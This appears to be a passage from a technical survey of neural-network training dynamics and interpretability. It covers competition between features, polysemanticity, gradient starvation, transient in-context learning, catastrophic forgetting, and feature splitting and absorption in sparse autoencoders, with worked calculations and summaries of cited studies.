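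A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect is. Suppose two frequencies are perfectly aligned and each grows at the rate s², where s is its size. If they start at 0.11 and 0.10, the smaller one has only reached about 1 by the time the larger one reaches 10, so the larger one's initial lead of 10% has grown to a factor of about ten.

"Competition" is a loose description of this early phase. He and colleagues show that when the initial weights are small, each frequency in each neuron evolves almost independently of the others. The winning frequency starts growing rapidly before the others do, but it doesn't suppress them.

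Weight decay later removes the frequencies that lose the competition. The researchers trained a network on three quarters of all sums for p = 23. It first memorised those sums, with several frequencies growing in each neuron, and failed on new ones. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies, and the loss on new sums dropped sharply, a delayed success known as grokking. A label giving each neuron's strongest frequency during memorisation would probably still be right at the end of training, but a full list of the frequencies in each neuron would be out of date.

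A frequency that is suppressed in one neuron can also dominate another. With 512 neurons, all 11 frequencies for p = 23 survived, each in its own group of neurons. Ding and colleagues, by contrast, saw most circles vanish from the whole network. The larger number of neurons may not be the only reason for this difference, because the set-ups also differ in other ways, including the trained embeddings and the size of p.

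### Sharing by accident

Random initialization can also put two features in the same neuron even when there are enough neurons for both. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024). In their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, they work out the mechanism in a small network that encodes n features in m neurons, where m ≥ n, and recovers them through a ReLU. Each input has exactly one active feature, and the loss penalizes neuron activity with strength λ.

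Take the weights that connect one feature to all the neurons, and let ℓ be the length of the vector they form. Apart from a constant factor, and ignoring interference from other features, a weight of size w changes at the rate

(1 − ℓ²)w − λ

The first term comes from the benefit of representing the feature, and it is larger for larger weights. The penalty pushes all weights down equally. Weights above λ/(1 − ℓ²) therefore grow and smaller ones shrink. As ℓ approaches 1, this threshold rises and more of the weights shrink to zero, until a single neuron represents the feature, usually the one that started with the largest weight.

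Two features have the same favourite neuron with probability 1/m. If their weights on it have the same sign, each feature produces a false reading of the other, and training drives at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the false reading is negative and the ReLU removes it, so nothing separates the two features. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, which gives an expected number of shared neurons of about

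n²/(4m)

For 256 features, the formula gives an expected 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and four in a layer of 4,096. The trained networks covered this range of sizes and followed the formula closely. The layer would need more than 16,384 neurons, or 64 per feature, to bring the expected number below one.

The result depends on each input having only one active feature. If two features with opposite signs on one neuron were active together, they would cancel, which would create pressure to separate them during training. A reader raised this objection in a comment on *Incidental polysemanticity* and predicted that the effect would shrink or vanish if features occurred together often enough. The authors replied that unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that the point needed testing. They also acknowledge that developers seldom use this kind of penalty in practice.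 The 2024 paper finds that noise in the neurons can have the same effect, so the penalty isn't the only possible cause.

Two features may share a neuron by accident or because the network has too few neurons, and the neuron looks the same in both cases. Widening the layer would help distinguish them, because sharing forced by scarcity should stop once every feature can have its own neuron, whereas accidental sharing only halves each time the number of neurons doubles.

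Idle neurons in a single trained network suggest that its features share neurons for some reason other than scarcity. If 256 features occupy a layer of 256 neurons and 64 pairs share, 64 neurons are idle. Moving one feature of each pair to an idle neuron would leave the loss of the toy network unchanged, so a shortage of neurons can't be the reason for sharing. Without idle neurons, this move would be impossible. Conversely, Shi and colleagues point out that reading back more features than the layer has dimensions would prove that the network represents more features than it could keep separate. Both tests are hard to apply to a language model because nobody can list its features, and it remains unclear how much of the polysemanticity in such models is accidental.

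The literature uses "incidental" inconsistently. *Spectral Superposition* applies it to features that share dimensions because they rarely occur together. This sharing is an efficient use of space rather than an accident of random initialization. The paper contrasts these features with related ones, such as the days of the week, whose shared dimensions represent their order.

Some neurons also look polysemantic only because some words have several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard measures of polysemanticity to a dataset that includes such words. For the neurons that these measures flagged, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs with ambiguous words shared a word form, as "river bank" and "savings bank" do. A neuron that responds to both senses of "bank" may represent a single feature, the word itself, rather than several features that share the neuron.

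### Competition for the error signal

Features can compete even when the network has room for all of them, because a feature that helps predict the label adds little once other features already predict it. *On the Limits of Learning Representations with Label-Based Supervision* (Song, Stewart and colleagues, 2017) measures the value of a new feature by the information it adds about the label, given the features the network has already learned. These contributions cannot add up to more than the information in the label itself, however much training data there is. A label with ten equally likely values carries about 3.3 bits, so if a classifier learns 100 features, at least one of them adds no more than about 0.033 bits.

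The researchers tested the idea on images that each showed two handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset side by side. They trained a network to name the left digit, then froze it and trained a simple classifier to name the right digit from the network's activations. They varied how often the two digits matched, which determined how useful the right digit was for the original task, and how often they replaced the left digit with noise. When the left digit was legible more often, the network learned less about the right digit, even though the right digit predicted the label equally well. Across all versions, the classifier's accuracy had a correlation of 0.92 with the information that the right digit added.

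In the version where the two digits were unrelated and the left one was always legible, the second classifier named the right digit correctly 68% of the time. It reached 84% when it used an untrained network of the same design, so training on the left digit had made the right digit harder to read than it was with random weights. The classifier scored 90% to 91% with three networks that had learned from the images without labels, either by reconstructing them or by distinguishing real images from generated ones.

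Language models learn to predict the next token, which carries far more information than the name of a digit, so this limit is much looser for them. The underlying mechanism, which *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named gradient starvation, can still operate on individual examples. The gradient determines how training changes each weight. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to the probability the network assigns to the wrong class. Suppose one feature appears in every example of a class and a second feature in only a few. Once the first has raised the probability of the correct class from 50% to 99%, each example contributes only a fiftieth of its original gradient, and the network learns the second feature correspondingly slowly.

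*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this competition with points in a plane. When horizontal position was enough to separate the two classes, a network with 500 hidden units ignored vertical position. After a slight shift in the points made horizontal position insufficient, the network used both. Five hundred units are more than enough for two coordinates, so adding more would not have removed the competition.

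Starvation need not be permanent, because examples that the dominant feature gets wrong still produce a strong gradient. He et al. observed something similar in modular addition. Their network first memorised the sums that appeared in both orders in the training data, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3, while its accuracy on training sums that appeared in only one order fell to zero. It learned those after it had mastered the sums that appeared in both orders. A feature that is missing at an early checkpoint may still be learned later.

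### Learning in sequence and in parallel

A network can learn some features before others without the early ones holding back the late ones. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. The network has to multiply each of 1,024 features by a fixed number. Feature i appears with a frequency proportional to i^(−a), so features become rarer as i increases.

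If the network has a separate dimension for every feature, the value it has learned for feature i at time t is

(correct value) × (1 − e^(−cᵢt))

where cᵢ is proportional to the feature's frequency. With a = 1.1, the hundredth feature takes 158 times as long to learn as the first. The network therefore learns the features one after another, but nothing in the formula for one feature depends on any other. Rare features are late only because they seldom appear.

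Chen and colleagues then forced the features into superposition by compressing them into fewer dimensions with a fixed random matrix. The network learned all the features at similar rates. The compression mixes common and rare features, so each trained weight receives signals from both. Partway through training, the network without superposition had learned about 400 features and barely started on the others, while the compressed network had made some progress on all of them.

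This changed how quickly the total loss fell. In both cases it fell roughly as t^(−α) in the middle of training. Without superposition, α depended on the data and was only 0.09 when a = 1.1 and all features were equally important. With superposition, it was close to 1 for all the frequencies and importances that the researchers tried. The compressed network therefore had a lower loss for a while, but its loss eventually levelled off because it lacked the capacity to represent everything accurately.

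These results limit how far training can be described as a race between features. Features can finish developing in a fixed order without affecting one another, and features that interfere can develop together. In the second case, an early checkpoint would contain rough versions of many features instead of finished versions of a few, and researchers would need to check their labels for those features later in training.

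It is unclear how far this carries over to real networks, because they also learn the directions of their features. Chen and colleagues fixed those directions at random, so features could not compete for better ones. The compressed network also had a ReLU and adjustable constants at its output, unlike the other network. The researchers report that the exponent of 1 appears only with these additions, and they cannot yet explain its value.

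### A strategy that appears and fades

Whole strategies can compete during training, as single features can. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to label handwritten characters. Each input contained two labeled characters, followed by a third, the query, for the network to label. One of the first two always belonged to the same class as the query, and each class kept the same label throughout training.

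The network could therefore succeed by in-context learning, which means finding the example that resembled the query and copying its label, or by memorising the label of each of the 12,800 classes. To see which strategy it used, the researchers swapped the two labels in test inputs. A network using in-context learning then gives the label shown next to the matching character, while one relying on memory gives the label it learned in training.

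In-context learning appeared first and dominated early training. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network gradually shifted to a mixed strategy. It took the query's label from its weights, but could do so only if that label also appeared in the input. By the end, the network used only this mixed strategy and answered the swapped inputs with the labels stored in its weights.

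The networks changed less internally than in their behaviour. They had two layers of attention heads, which copy information from one position in the input to another. During in-context learning, heads in the first layer copied information about each character to the label that followed it. Heads in the second layer used this information to find the label whose character matched the query, and copied that label to the output. Later, the first-layer heads attended to their own position instead, so each label's position carried information about the label itself. The second-layer heads still found a matching position and copied its label, and their weights barely changed.

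Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining layers from different checkpoints. When they paired the second layer from the end of training with the first layer from an earlier checkpoint, the network behaved as it had at that earlier checkpoint, except at the very start of training. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the behaviour stopped changing. A researcher who had examined only the second layer could have correctly described what its heads copy and would have found the same heads at the end of training, but the conclusion that the network learns from the examples in its input would have become false by then.

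The two strategies also helped each other, so the paper calls their relationship "coopetition", a term from game theory. When the researchers changed the data so that only in-context learning could work, the network got stuck for a long time. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer from a network that had finished training on the original data. The mixed strategy thus helps build a component that in-context learning needs. But when a network had fully learned the mixed strategy before training on the original data, in-context learning never appeared.

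The researchers reproduced this pattern with a simple loss function:

(E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖²

E₁ is the error of the in-context strategy, which depends on three vectors a, b and c. E₂ is the error of the mixed strategy, which depends on d, b and c. Because both strategies use b and c, progress on one helps the other. The last term penalises having both a and d, because the first layer cannot fully support both strategies. The vector d has more entries than a and takes longer to learn, so the in-context strategy forms first. If μ is above zero, that strategy can't bring the first part of the loss to zero on its own, so the model eventually learns d, and a shrinks back to zero. If μ is zero, the in-context strategy stays.

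This suggested that in-context learning would last if it worked as well as the mixed strategy. In the original data, the matching character and the query were different drawings, which made them harder to match. When the researchers used the same drawing for both, in-context learning persisted. With this change, it also showed no sign of fading during the runs in 12-layer transformers. Whether the early strategy lasted therefore depended on a detail of the training data that a researcher could not have learned from the network's weights at an early checkpoint.

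## When a new task displaces old features

In most of the experiments described so far, the task stayed the same during training. Developers often continue training on something new, and performance on the old task then usually drops, sometimes to the level of guessing, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Neural Succession*, Dipu, Shamil and Chowdhury (2026) compare this to a new species arriving in an occupied habitat, where it may displace the residents or settle alongside them. In their experiments, a score computed before the new task began predicted fairly well how much a network would forget. But the equations ecologists use for competing species did not describe the network's features.

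### A score computed in advance

Suppose a network has learned task A and is about to train on task B. Dipu and colleagues freeze the network and measure how well a probe can do task B from its current activations. For comparison, they shuffle task B's labels, which leaves nothing to learn. The compatibility of B with A is

ρ = 1 − √(error with true labels / error with shuffled labels)

A score of 0 means the activations are no more useful for task B than for random labels, and a score of 1 means they already support task B perfectly. If the error is 0.40 with true labels and 0.50 with shuffled ones, ρ is about 0.11.

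The formula comes from *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (Li and Hiratani, 2025), which uses it to choose the order in which a network should learn several tasks. Li and Hiratani take the square root because the error in their linear model depends on the square of the correlation between tasks. They also average the scores from A to B and from B to A. Dipu and colleagues use only the score from A to B, since the other would require a network that has already learned B.

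### Why an unsupported task must change the network

A short argument links low compatibility to change inside the network. Take a network that has learned task B, together with a good probe for B. Now apply the same probe to the activations from before the training. If these differ by a distance D on average, the probe's loss can differ by at most λRD, where R limits the size of the probe's weights and λ limits how quickly the loss changes with its output. So if the activations have barely moved, they must have supported task B almost as well before training. If the best probe on the old activations instead missed the target loss by an amount H, then

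D ≥ H / (λR)

This sets a minimum for how far the activations move on task B's inputs, but not for the damage to task A. To relate the two, Dipu and colleagues define σ, the smallest amount of damage to A per unit of movement, but they do not measure it. If the network can learn B by moving only in directions that A does not use, σ is zero and the argument does not rule out learning B without forgetting anything.

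The theoretical argument is about H, while the experiments use ρ. Among networks about to learn the same new task, the correlation between 1 − ρ and H was 0.69, but the confidence interval ran from −0.14 to 0.94. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect more forgetting at low compatibility, but the evidence for this comes from the experiments.

### How well the score predicted forgetting

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Dipu and colleagues divided the classes into five tasks, such as telling airplanes from cars, which gives 20 ordered pairs of tasks. For each pair, they trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the first task, computed the score, and then trained it on the second. Each task had its own output layer. Forgetting, measured as the drop in accuracy on the first task, averaged about 30 percentage points.

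Averaged over three repeats, compatibility had a correlation of −0.789 with forgetting. To test how well compatibility predicts forgetting, the researchers fitted a line to 19 pairs and used it to predict the remaining one. These predictions were off by 7.6 points on average, compared with 10.0 points from predicting the mean of the other 19 pairs.

The 20 pairs are not independent because they come from only five tasks, so the researchers reassigned the five task names in the table of scores in all 120 possible ways. Eight of these assignments gave a correlation at least as strong as the real one, so p = 0.067. A separate run gave p = 0.033. Experiments that directly altered the relation between tasks are more convincing. Scrambling some pixels in images of handwritten digits gave a correlation of −0.80 over 96 transitions, and rotating photographs gave −0.72 over 48.

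Dipu and colleagues count two tasks as coexisting if the network loses less than 20 points on the first. Three of the 20 pairs met this standard, and they were the three with the highest compatibility. If the pairs were independent, the chance of such a match would be 1 in 1,140. The standard is lenient, though, for a task where guessing gives 50%.

They also built 60 pairs from tasks that involved only vehicles or only animals, and lowered the limit to 10 points. Eight of the 24 same-domain pairs coexisted, compared with none of the 36 mixed-domain pairs. The score correlated only weakly with forgetting here (−0.19), so whether both tasks came from the same domain mattered in ways the score didn't capture.

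The score also did poorly on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With ten tasks of ten classes each, the correlation was −0.38, −0.18 or +0.05, depending on how the researchers grouped the classes. They attribute this to the scores being nearly equal for all pairs. If the relation between score and forgetting stays the same but the spread of the scores shrinks to a fraction s of what it was, a correlation of size r shrinks to

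rs / √(1 − r² + r²s²)

For the three groupings, this predicts 0.32, 0.30 and 0.13, which roughly matches the observed decline. When a single output layer had to distinguish the classes of all tasks, the correlation was −0.20, which could easily be due to chance.

### Room for both tasks

Compatibility doesn't measure whether the network has room for both tasks, so displacement may not mean that it lacks room. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined capacity more directly in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They pretrained two small language models of the same size on English and Spanish, one on 20 tokens per parameter (adjustable weight) and the other on 17,000. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text that the models had generated before fine-tuning.

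The model with less pretraining got better at Spanish without getting worse at English. The other could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, as one would expect if it had little spare capacity. With only a weak penalty, even models with spare capacity forgot severely. Forgetting is therefore not evidence that a network has run out of capacity, because training on new data alone does nothing to preserve what it learned earlier. Marek and colleagues inferred spare capacity from model size and the amount of pretraining, so their experiment cannot show which features were displaced.

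### Testing the ecological equations

Taken literally, the ecological comparison implies that feature strengths follow equations such as Lotka–Volterra:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(rᵢ − Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the strength of feature i, rᵢ is its growth rate without competition, and aᵢⱼ is how strongly feature j suppresses it. The equation is useful only if the coefficients stay constant long enough for it to predict something.

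Dipu and colleagues set pass criteria before running their tests, and chose training settings that produced substantial forgetting. They calculated competition coefficients from the network's Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives.

| Test | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition coefficients for whole tasks | Correlation with forgetting of at least 0.5, with p ≤ 0.05 | 0.18, with p = 0.54 |
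| Competition coefficients for features | Median partial correlation above 0.10 | At most 0.105; at most 6.7% significant |
| Lotka–Volterra with fixed coefficients | Better than simpler baselines in most transitions | Better in 0 of 60 |
| Lotka–Volterra in short windows | Some windows with stable coefficients | 0 of 330 |
| Competition for resources | Identifiable resources | 1.9% of candidate directions |

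The paper counts the result for individual features as a failure, although 0.105 is just above the threshold and closer to it than the other results. The share of significant results is still little more than the 5% expected by chance at the usual significance level.

The Lotka–Volterra result is much clearer, because the model predicted held-out parts of the training run very poorly. Its median R² was −29.2, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is as good as always predicting the mean of the data. Its squared error was therefore about 30 times that of predicting the mean. The researchers also used two baselines, one that assumed constant rates of change and one that shuffled the coefficients among the features.

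These coefficients, which came from the Jacobian, were not stable even in the test on short windows. This makes it less likely that a better method of estimating them would have worked.

The last test used a theory in which the species that can survive on the least of a shared resource wins. Applying this theory to a network requires directions that act as the resource. The researchers found such directions in only 1.9% of cases, and predictions based on those directions had a precision of zero.

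Simpler measurements inside the network also correlated less strongly with forgetting than the compatibility score did. Across the 20 task pairs in this comparison, the correlation in absolute value was 0.72 for compatibility, 0.45 for the alignment of the two tasks' gradients, and close to zero for the similarity of their representations. In these experiments, the ecological comparison was useful for whole tasks but not for the features that supposedly compete.

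### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Lotka–Volterra equations have so many coefficients that they can fit a single training run well and still be wrong about which features compete. Suppose two features trade places during a run in such a way that their strengths always add up to 1. Take coefficients that fit feature 1, and add the same number c to r₁, a₁₁ and a₁₂. This changes the predicted growth rate, relative to the feature's size, by

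c(1 − x₁ − x₂)

which is zero throughout the run. Every value of c therefore fits equally well, including values that make a₁₂ negative, so that feature 2 appears to help feature 1 instead of suppressing it. The data can distinguish these versions only where the strengths no longer add up to 1. Predicting a held-out part of the run is a stronger test because the researcher can't adjust the coefficients to match it.

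The modular-addition experiments showed that fitting rates of change is easier than predicting a trajectory, where each error affects the next step. Small errors in an otherwise correct equation can cause poor long-range predictions, so it is important to compare those predictions with simple baselines.

*Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* fits a more flexible equation to a toy network that learns several tasks in turn. The equation relates the change in a feature's strength to its current strength, its overlap with other features, and the time since it first appeared. The method starts with 286 candidate terms, from polynomials up to degree 10, and discards those with small coefficients. In the fitted equation, features that are weak and overlap heavily with others lose the most strength, while strong features survive despite overlap. This is a plausible hypothesis about forgetting,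 but the fit alone doesn't show that the equation would predict a new run.

### Lost accuracy and lost features

Dipu and colleagues measure forgetting as lost accuracy, which doesn't show what happened to the features. Training on task B normally leaves task A's output layer alone but changes the layers before it. Accuracy on A can then fall because the network no longer represents the features that A needs, or because it represents them in a form that the old output layer can't use. Training a new read-out on task A can help distinguish the two. If accuracy recovers, the information was still there, but if it doesn't, the information may be gone or may need a different read-out.

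Two studies of image networks reached different conclusions. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* used a crosscoder to follow the most important features of a vision transformer through the same kind of two-class CIFAR-10 tasks. Overlap between features changed little, but their vectors became shorter as the network learned later tasks. If the old output layers had merely become misaligned, replacing them with new ones built from the current decoder vectors should have restored accuracy. Accuracy recovered for the first task but only marginally for the others, so the paper concludes that the shortening of the vectors was the main cause of forgetting.

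In *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), a linear translation between the new and old activations restored most of the lost accuracy, though usually not all of it. The difference in methods may explain part of the disagreement. An output layer built from a crosscoder's decoder vectors can use only what the crosscoder captured, so it may miss information that a translation of the full activations would recover.

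The distinction also affects how to interpret replay, which mixes stored examples of the old task into the new training. In Dipu and colleagues' experiments, at most 325 examples were enough to keep accuracy within 10% of its original level for every pair. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) found in *Heads collapse, features stay* that very few examples keep old classes separable in the activations, but that protecting the network's outputs typically takes many more. The features in Dipu and colleagues' experiments may therefore have survived with fewer examples than were needed to preserve accuracy.

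### Hidden facts in language models

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To see whether the facts were gone, they briefly retrained the model on half of the original people and tested it on the other half. When they did this at the end of the new training, accuracy on the tested half was still about 96%. The model couldn't have worked out those facts from the half it was retrained on, so it must have kept them.

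In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain how new training can hide facts in this way. They first trained a small transformer on facts about two groups of people, with each group's answers drawn from a separate list, so that no one in group A shared a hometown with anyone in group B. They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from group B's list. Accuracy on group A collapsed, then partly recovered even though the training data never included group A again, and then slowly declined.

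The collapse came from a shift that all the old facts shared. Questions about hometowns look alike, so training on the new people moved the activations for every such question towards the new answers. The facts in group A kept their positions relative to one another, but answers from the other list now outscored the correct ones. Subtracting the average change from the model's output scores removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

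The recovery depends on normalization, a step that rescales each activation to a fixed length. A large shared shift therefore shrinks the part of the activation that identifies an individual fact. At first this doesn't harm the new facts, because the model hasn't learned them individually. Once it has, the shared shift interferes with them, and further training reduces the shift, which also makes the old facts accessible again.

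The same researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They then removed the single direction that accounted for most of the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. It worked even for a model trained on facts about real products, whose recall of the old facts had declined without recovering. A steady loss of accuracy can therefore come mostly from a shift that training never reverses. The slow decline that remained after the edit looks more like erasure.

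Some forgetting starts in the last step of the read-out, where a language model compares the activation with each token's output vector to score that token as the next one. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, continued the pretraining of several models on Korean text and measured how much worse they became at predicting English text and code. Freezing the output vectors that received only very small gradients, mostly those of tokens rare in the Korean text, prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five models. Training lowers the score of every token except the correct one, so the vectors of tokens absent from the Korean text receive only gradients that lower their scores. These gradients are tiny, but the optimizer, Adam, rescales them into full-sized steps.

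Yet restoring the drifted vectors after training reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. Changes in the read-out can cause forgetting that isn't easy to undo, perhaps because the rest of the network adapts to them. Where the forgetting arises also depends on the data. When Han and colleagues trained two of the models on English instructions instead, freezing the output vectors made almost no difference.

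### From unused to erased

A model may lose a feature some time after it stops using it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, followed both changes in transformers trained on an artificial grammar. In one version, the grammar allowed six ways of writing each symbol, and the fine-tuning data used only three. The models soon stopped producing the other three, but when one appeared in the input, they still treated it as equivalent to the permitted forms and used it to predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

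The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Steps in a consistent direction cover a distance proportional to the number of steps, while random steps cover a distance proportional to the square root of that number. Halving the learning rate should therefore double the time a consistent change takes and quadruple the time a random one takes. The change in the models' output followed the first pattern, and the change in their internal representations followed the second. This suggests that the unused representations wore away through accumulated noise rather than being actively removed by training. A penalty for moving away from the original weights could preserve these representations while the output still changed as before.

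Luo and colleagues found a similar sequence in a small model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model largely stopped producing French well before step 100, but its representation of French began to deteriorate only after that. In larger code models, they saw the same delay only in limited cases. When they added French back to the training data before the deterioration began, the small model recovered French immediately, but its ability to relearn French dropped significantly once the deterioration had begun. The model was already producing almost no French by then, so its output alone would not have shown when the loss became harder to reverse.

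## Feature splitting and feature absorption

A dictionary's latents can change even when the network's features do not. A general latent may split into several narrow ones, fail to activate on some of the inputs that its label covers, or become a mixture of two features, depending on how many latents the dictionary has and how often features occur together.

### Why larger dictionaries split

A small dictionary may have one latent that is active on all punctuation marks. A larger dictionary trained on the same activations may instead have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, and none for punctuation in general. This is called feature splitting. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, use this example to warn that the lost general category may be the one that matters for the network's behaviour.

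A small calculation shows why extra latents lead to splitting. Suppose the three marks are equally common, and a network represents each as the sum of two vectors, one of length 1 that all marks share and one of length ½ that is specific to the mark, with all these vectors at right angles to each other. If the dictionary has only one latent for punctuation, the best decoder vector points towards the average of the three activations, which leaves a squared error of about 0.17 for each mark. Three latents, one per mark, reduce the error to zero.

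A dictionary with four latents could keep the general one and add a latent for each mark's specific vector. Its error would also be zero, but each mark would need two active latents, with strengths 1 and ½, instead of the split dictionary's single latent with a strength of about 1.12. The sparsity penalty therefore favours dropping the general latent even if the dictionary has room for it.

Independent features can merge into narrow latents for the same reason, as in the earlier example of "French text about dogs". *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary needs six latents to cover the colours and shapes separately, and nine to have one for each combination, such as "blue square". For ten colours and ten shapes, the numbers are 20 and 100,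 so only a dictionary with many latents to spare can have one for each combination.

### Finer structure or spare latents?

Researchers disagree about what split latents reveal. Some splits clearly follow a distinction in the text. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google. One dictionary had a latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues don't consider this kind of splitting a problem in itself, because a researcher can easily find both latents and may even prefer them separate.

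But a dictionary can also split features when the data contain no finer ones. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues, who used points from two equally common round clusters in 100 dimensions. The data have only two underlying features, yet for every sparsity penalty up to about λ = 7, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents. The comparison assumes unlimited data, so a larger sample would not have changed the result.

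Dictionaries for language models also seem to use latents in this way. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found that a positional property with only two possible values was spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme. The survey by Shi and colleagues describes another case, in which a single direction had no effect on a network's output after the first token. An ordinary dictionary used 593 latents for this direction, while one trained to preserve the network's output used two.

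A split can also reflect a single real structure in the network rather than separate features. If a network arranges the days of the week in a circle, a dictionary can approximate the circle with many latents that each cover a short arc. A larger dictionary would divide the same circle into shorter arcs.

Finding narrower latents in a larger dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the network makes the same distinctions. Better evidence would come from changing each split latent separately and checking whether the network's behaviour changes in different ways. Shi and colleagues found no study establishing separate roles for the split latents in GPT-2 small.

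Adding latents does not always make it possible to isolate a concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of inputs. They prove that no group of ReLU latents can be active together on exactly that set if other inputs lie between its members in activation space. For example, if commas lie between full stops and question marks, no group of latents can pick out "punctuation other than commas" in this way, however large the dictionary is.

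### Are latents canonical units?

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would find the network's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested whether dictionaries meet this standard, mainly using eight for GPT-2 small with 768 to 98,304 latents.

To test completeness, they moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Adding a latent usually reduced the error if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder vector in the smaller dictionary. For example, a dictionary with 1,536 latents had one that was active on "make sure", while the dictionary with 768 latents had nothing similar. On those inputs, the smaller dictionary's error was 3.29, compared with 2.52 for the larger one. Adding all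 such latents reduced the smaller dictionary's error by about 10%, according to Shi and colleagues. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing information, and its latents weren't just coarser versions of those in the larger one.

Adding a latent to the smaller dictionary usually increased the reconstruction error if its similarity to an existing latent was above 0.7, because the dictionary then reconstructed the same information twice. Such latents worked only as replacements for the existing latents they resembled. Some resembled several existing latents at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

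Latents in large dictionaries may not be atomic. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, with 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 dictionary. It represented each decoder vector using about four of its own latents. For example, a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with "E". Given only the descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

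The evidence against completeness is stronger than the evidence against atomicity. The error measurements used the network's activations. The second autoencoder used only decoder vectors and left 45% of their variance unexplained. As Shi and colleagues point out, nobody tested the parts it found against activations or by intervening on the network. GPT-2 might have a feature for Einstein whose direction happens to lie near the directions for science and Germany. The Einstein latent would then be a unit of the network, even though the second autoencoder splits it neatly into parts.

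Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Dictionaries used to compare two checkpoints should therefore at least be the same size, although even dictionaries of the same size can differ between seeds.

### How absorption lowers the loss

In feature absorption, narrow latents take over only some of a general latent's cases, so the general latent stops activating on those cases but still activates on the rest. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in a Gemma dictionary that seemed to detect tokens starting with "S". It had an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short", which had its own latent.

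The "short" latent had absorbed the missing information. Its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction of a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general latent's similarity. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it added roughly the same amount of that direction. Removing the latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but removing it had no significant effect if the researchers first took out the probe's direction.

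Absorption follows from the loss. Suppose features 1 and 2 have perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂ of length 1, and feature 2 occurs only with feature 1, just as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". Feature 1 occurs alone on 20% of inputs, and both features occur on another 10%, always with strength 1. A faithful dictionary has the decoder vectors w₁ and w₂, while an absorbing dictionary has w₁ and (w₁ + w₂)/√2. The table compares their L1 penalties, which are the summed strengths of the active latents.

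| Input | Probability | Faithful dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 alone | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both features | 0.1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Average cost over all inputs | | 0.40 | 0.34 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every input exactly, because w₁ + w₂ is √2 times the absorbing dictionary's second decoder vector. The sparsity penalty therefore decides between them, and it favours absorption. An encoder that produces the required strengths is

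z₁ = ReLU((w₁ − w₂)·x)

z₂ = ReLU(√2 w₂·x)

When both features are present, z₁ is 1 − 1 = 0. The general latent is now inactive on a third of the inputs that contain feature 1. Its decoder vector still points exactly along w₁, so a researcher who looked only at decoder vectors would not notice the missing activations.

The calculation keeps all decoder vectors at length 1. Leask and colleagues explain that without such a rule, training could make the penalty arbitrarily small by lengthening the decoder vectors and shrinking the latents' strengths. Chanin and colleagues use an unscaled vector w₁ + w₂ in their proof, which would make the absorbing dictionary's penalty 0.30 here but would not change the conclusion.

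Training can reach the absorbing dictionary gradually. If the second decoder vector points along w₂ + δw₁, with δ between 0 and 1, the cost of an input with both features is

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

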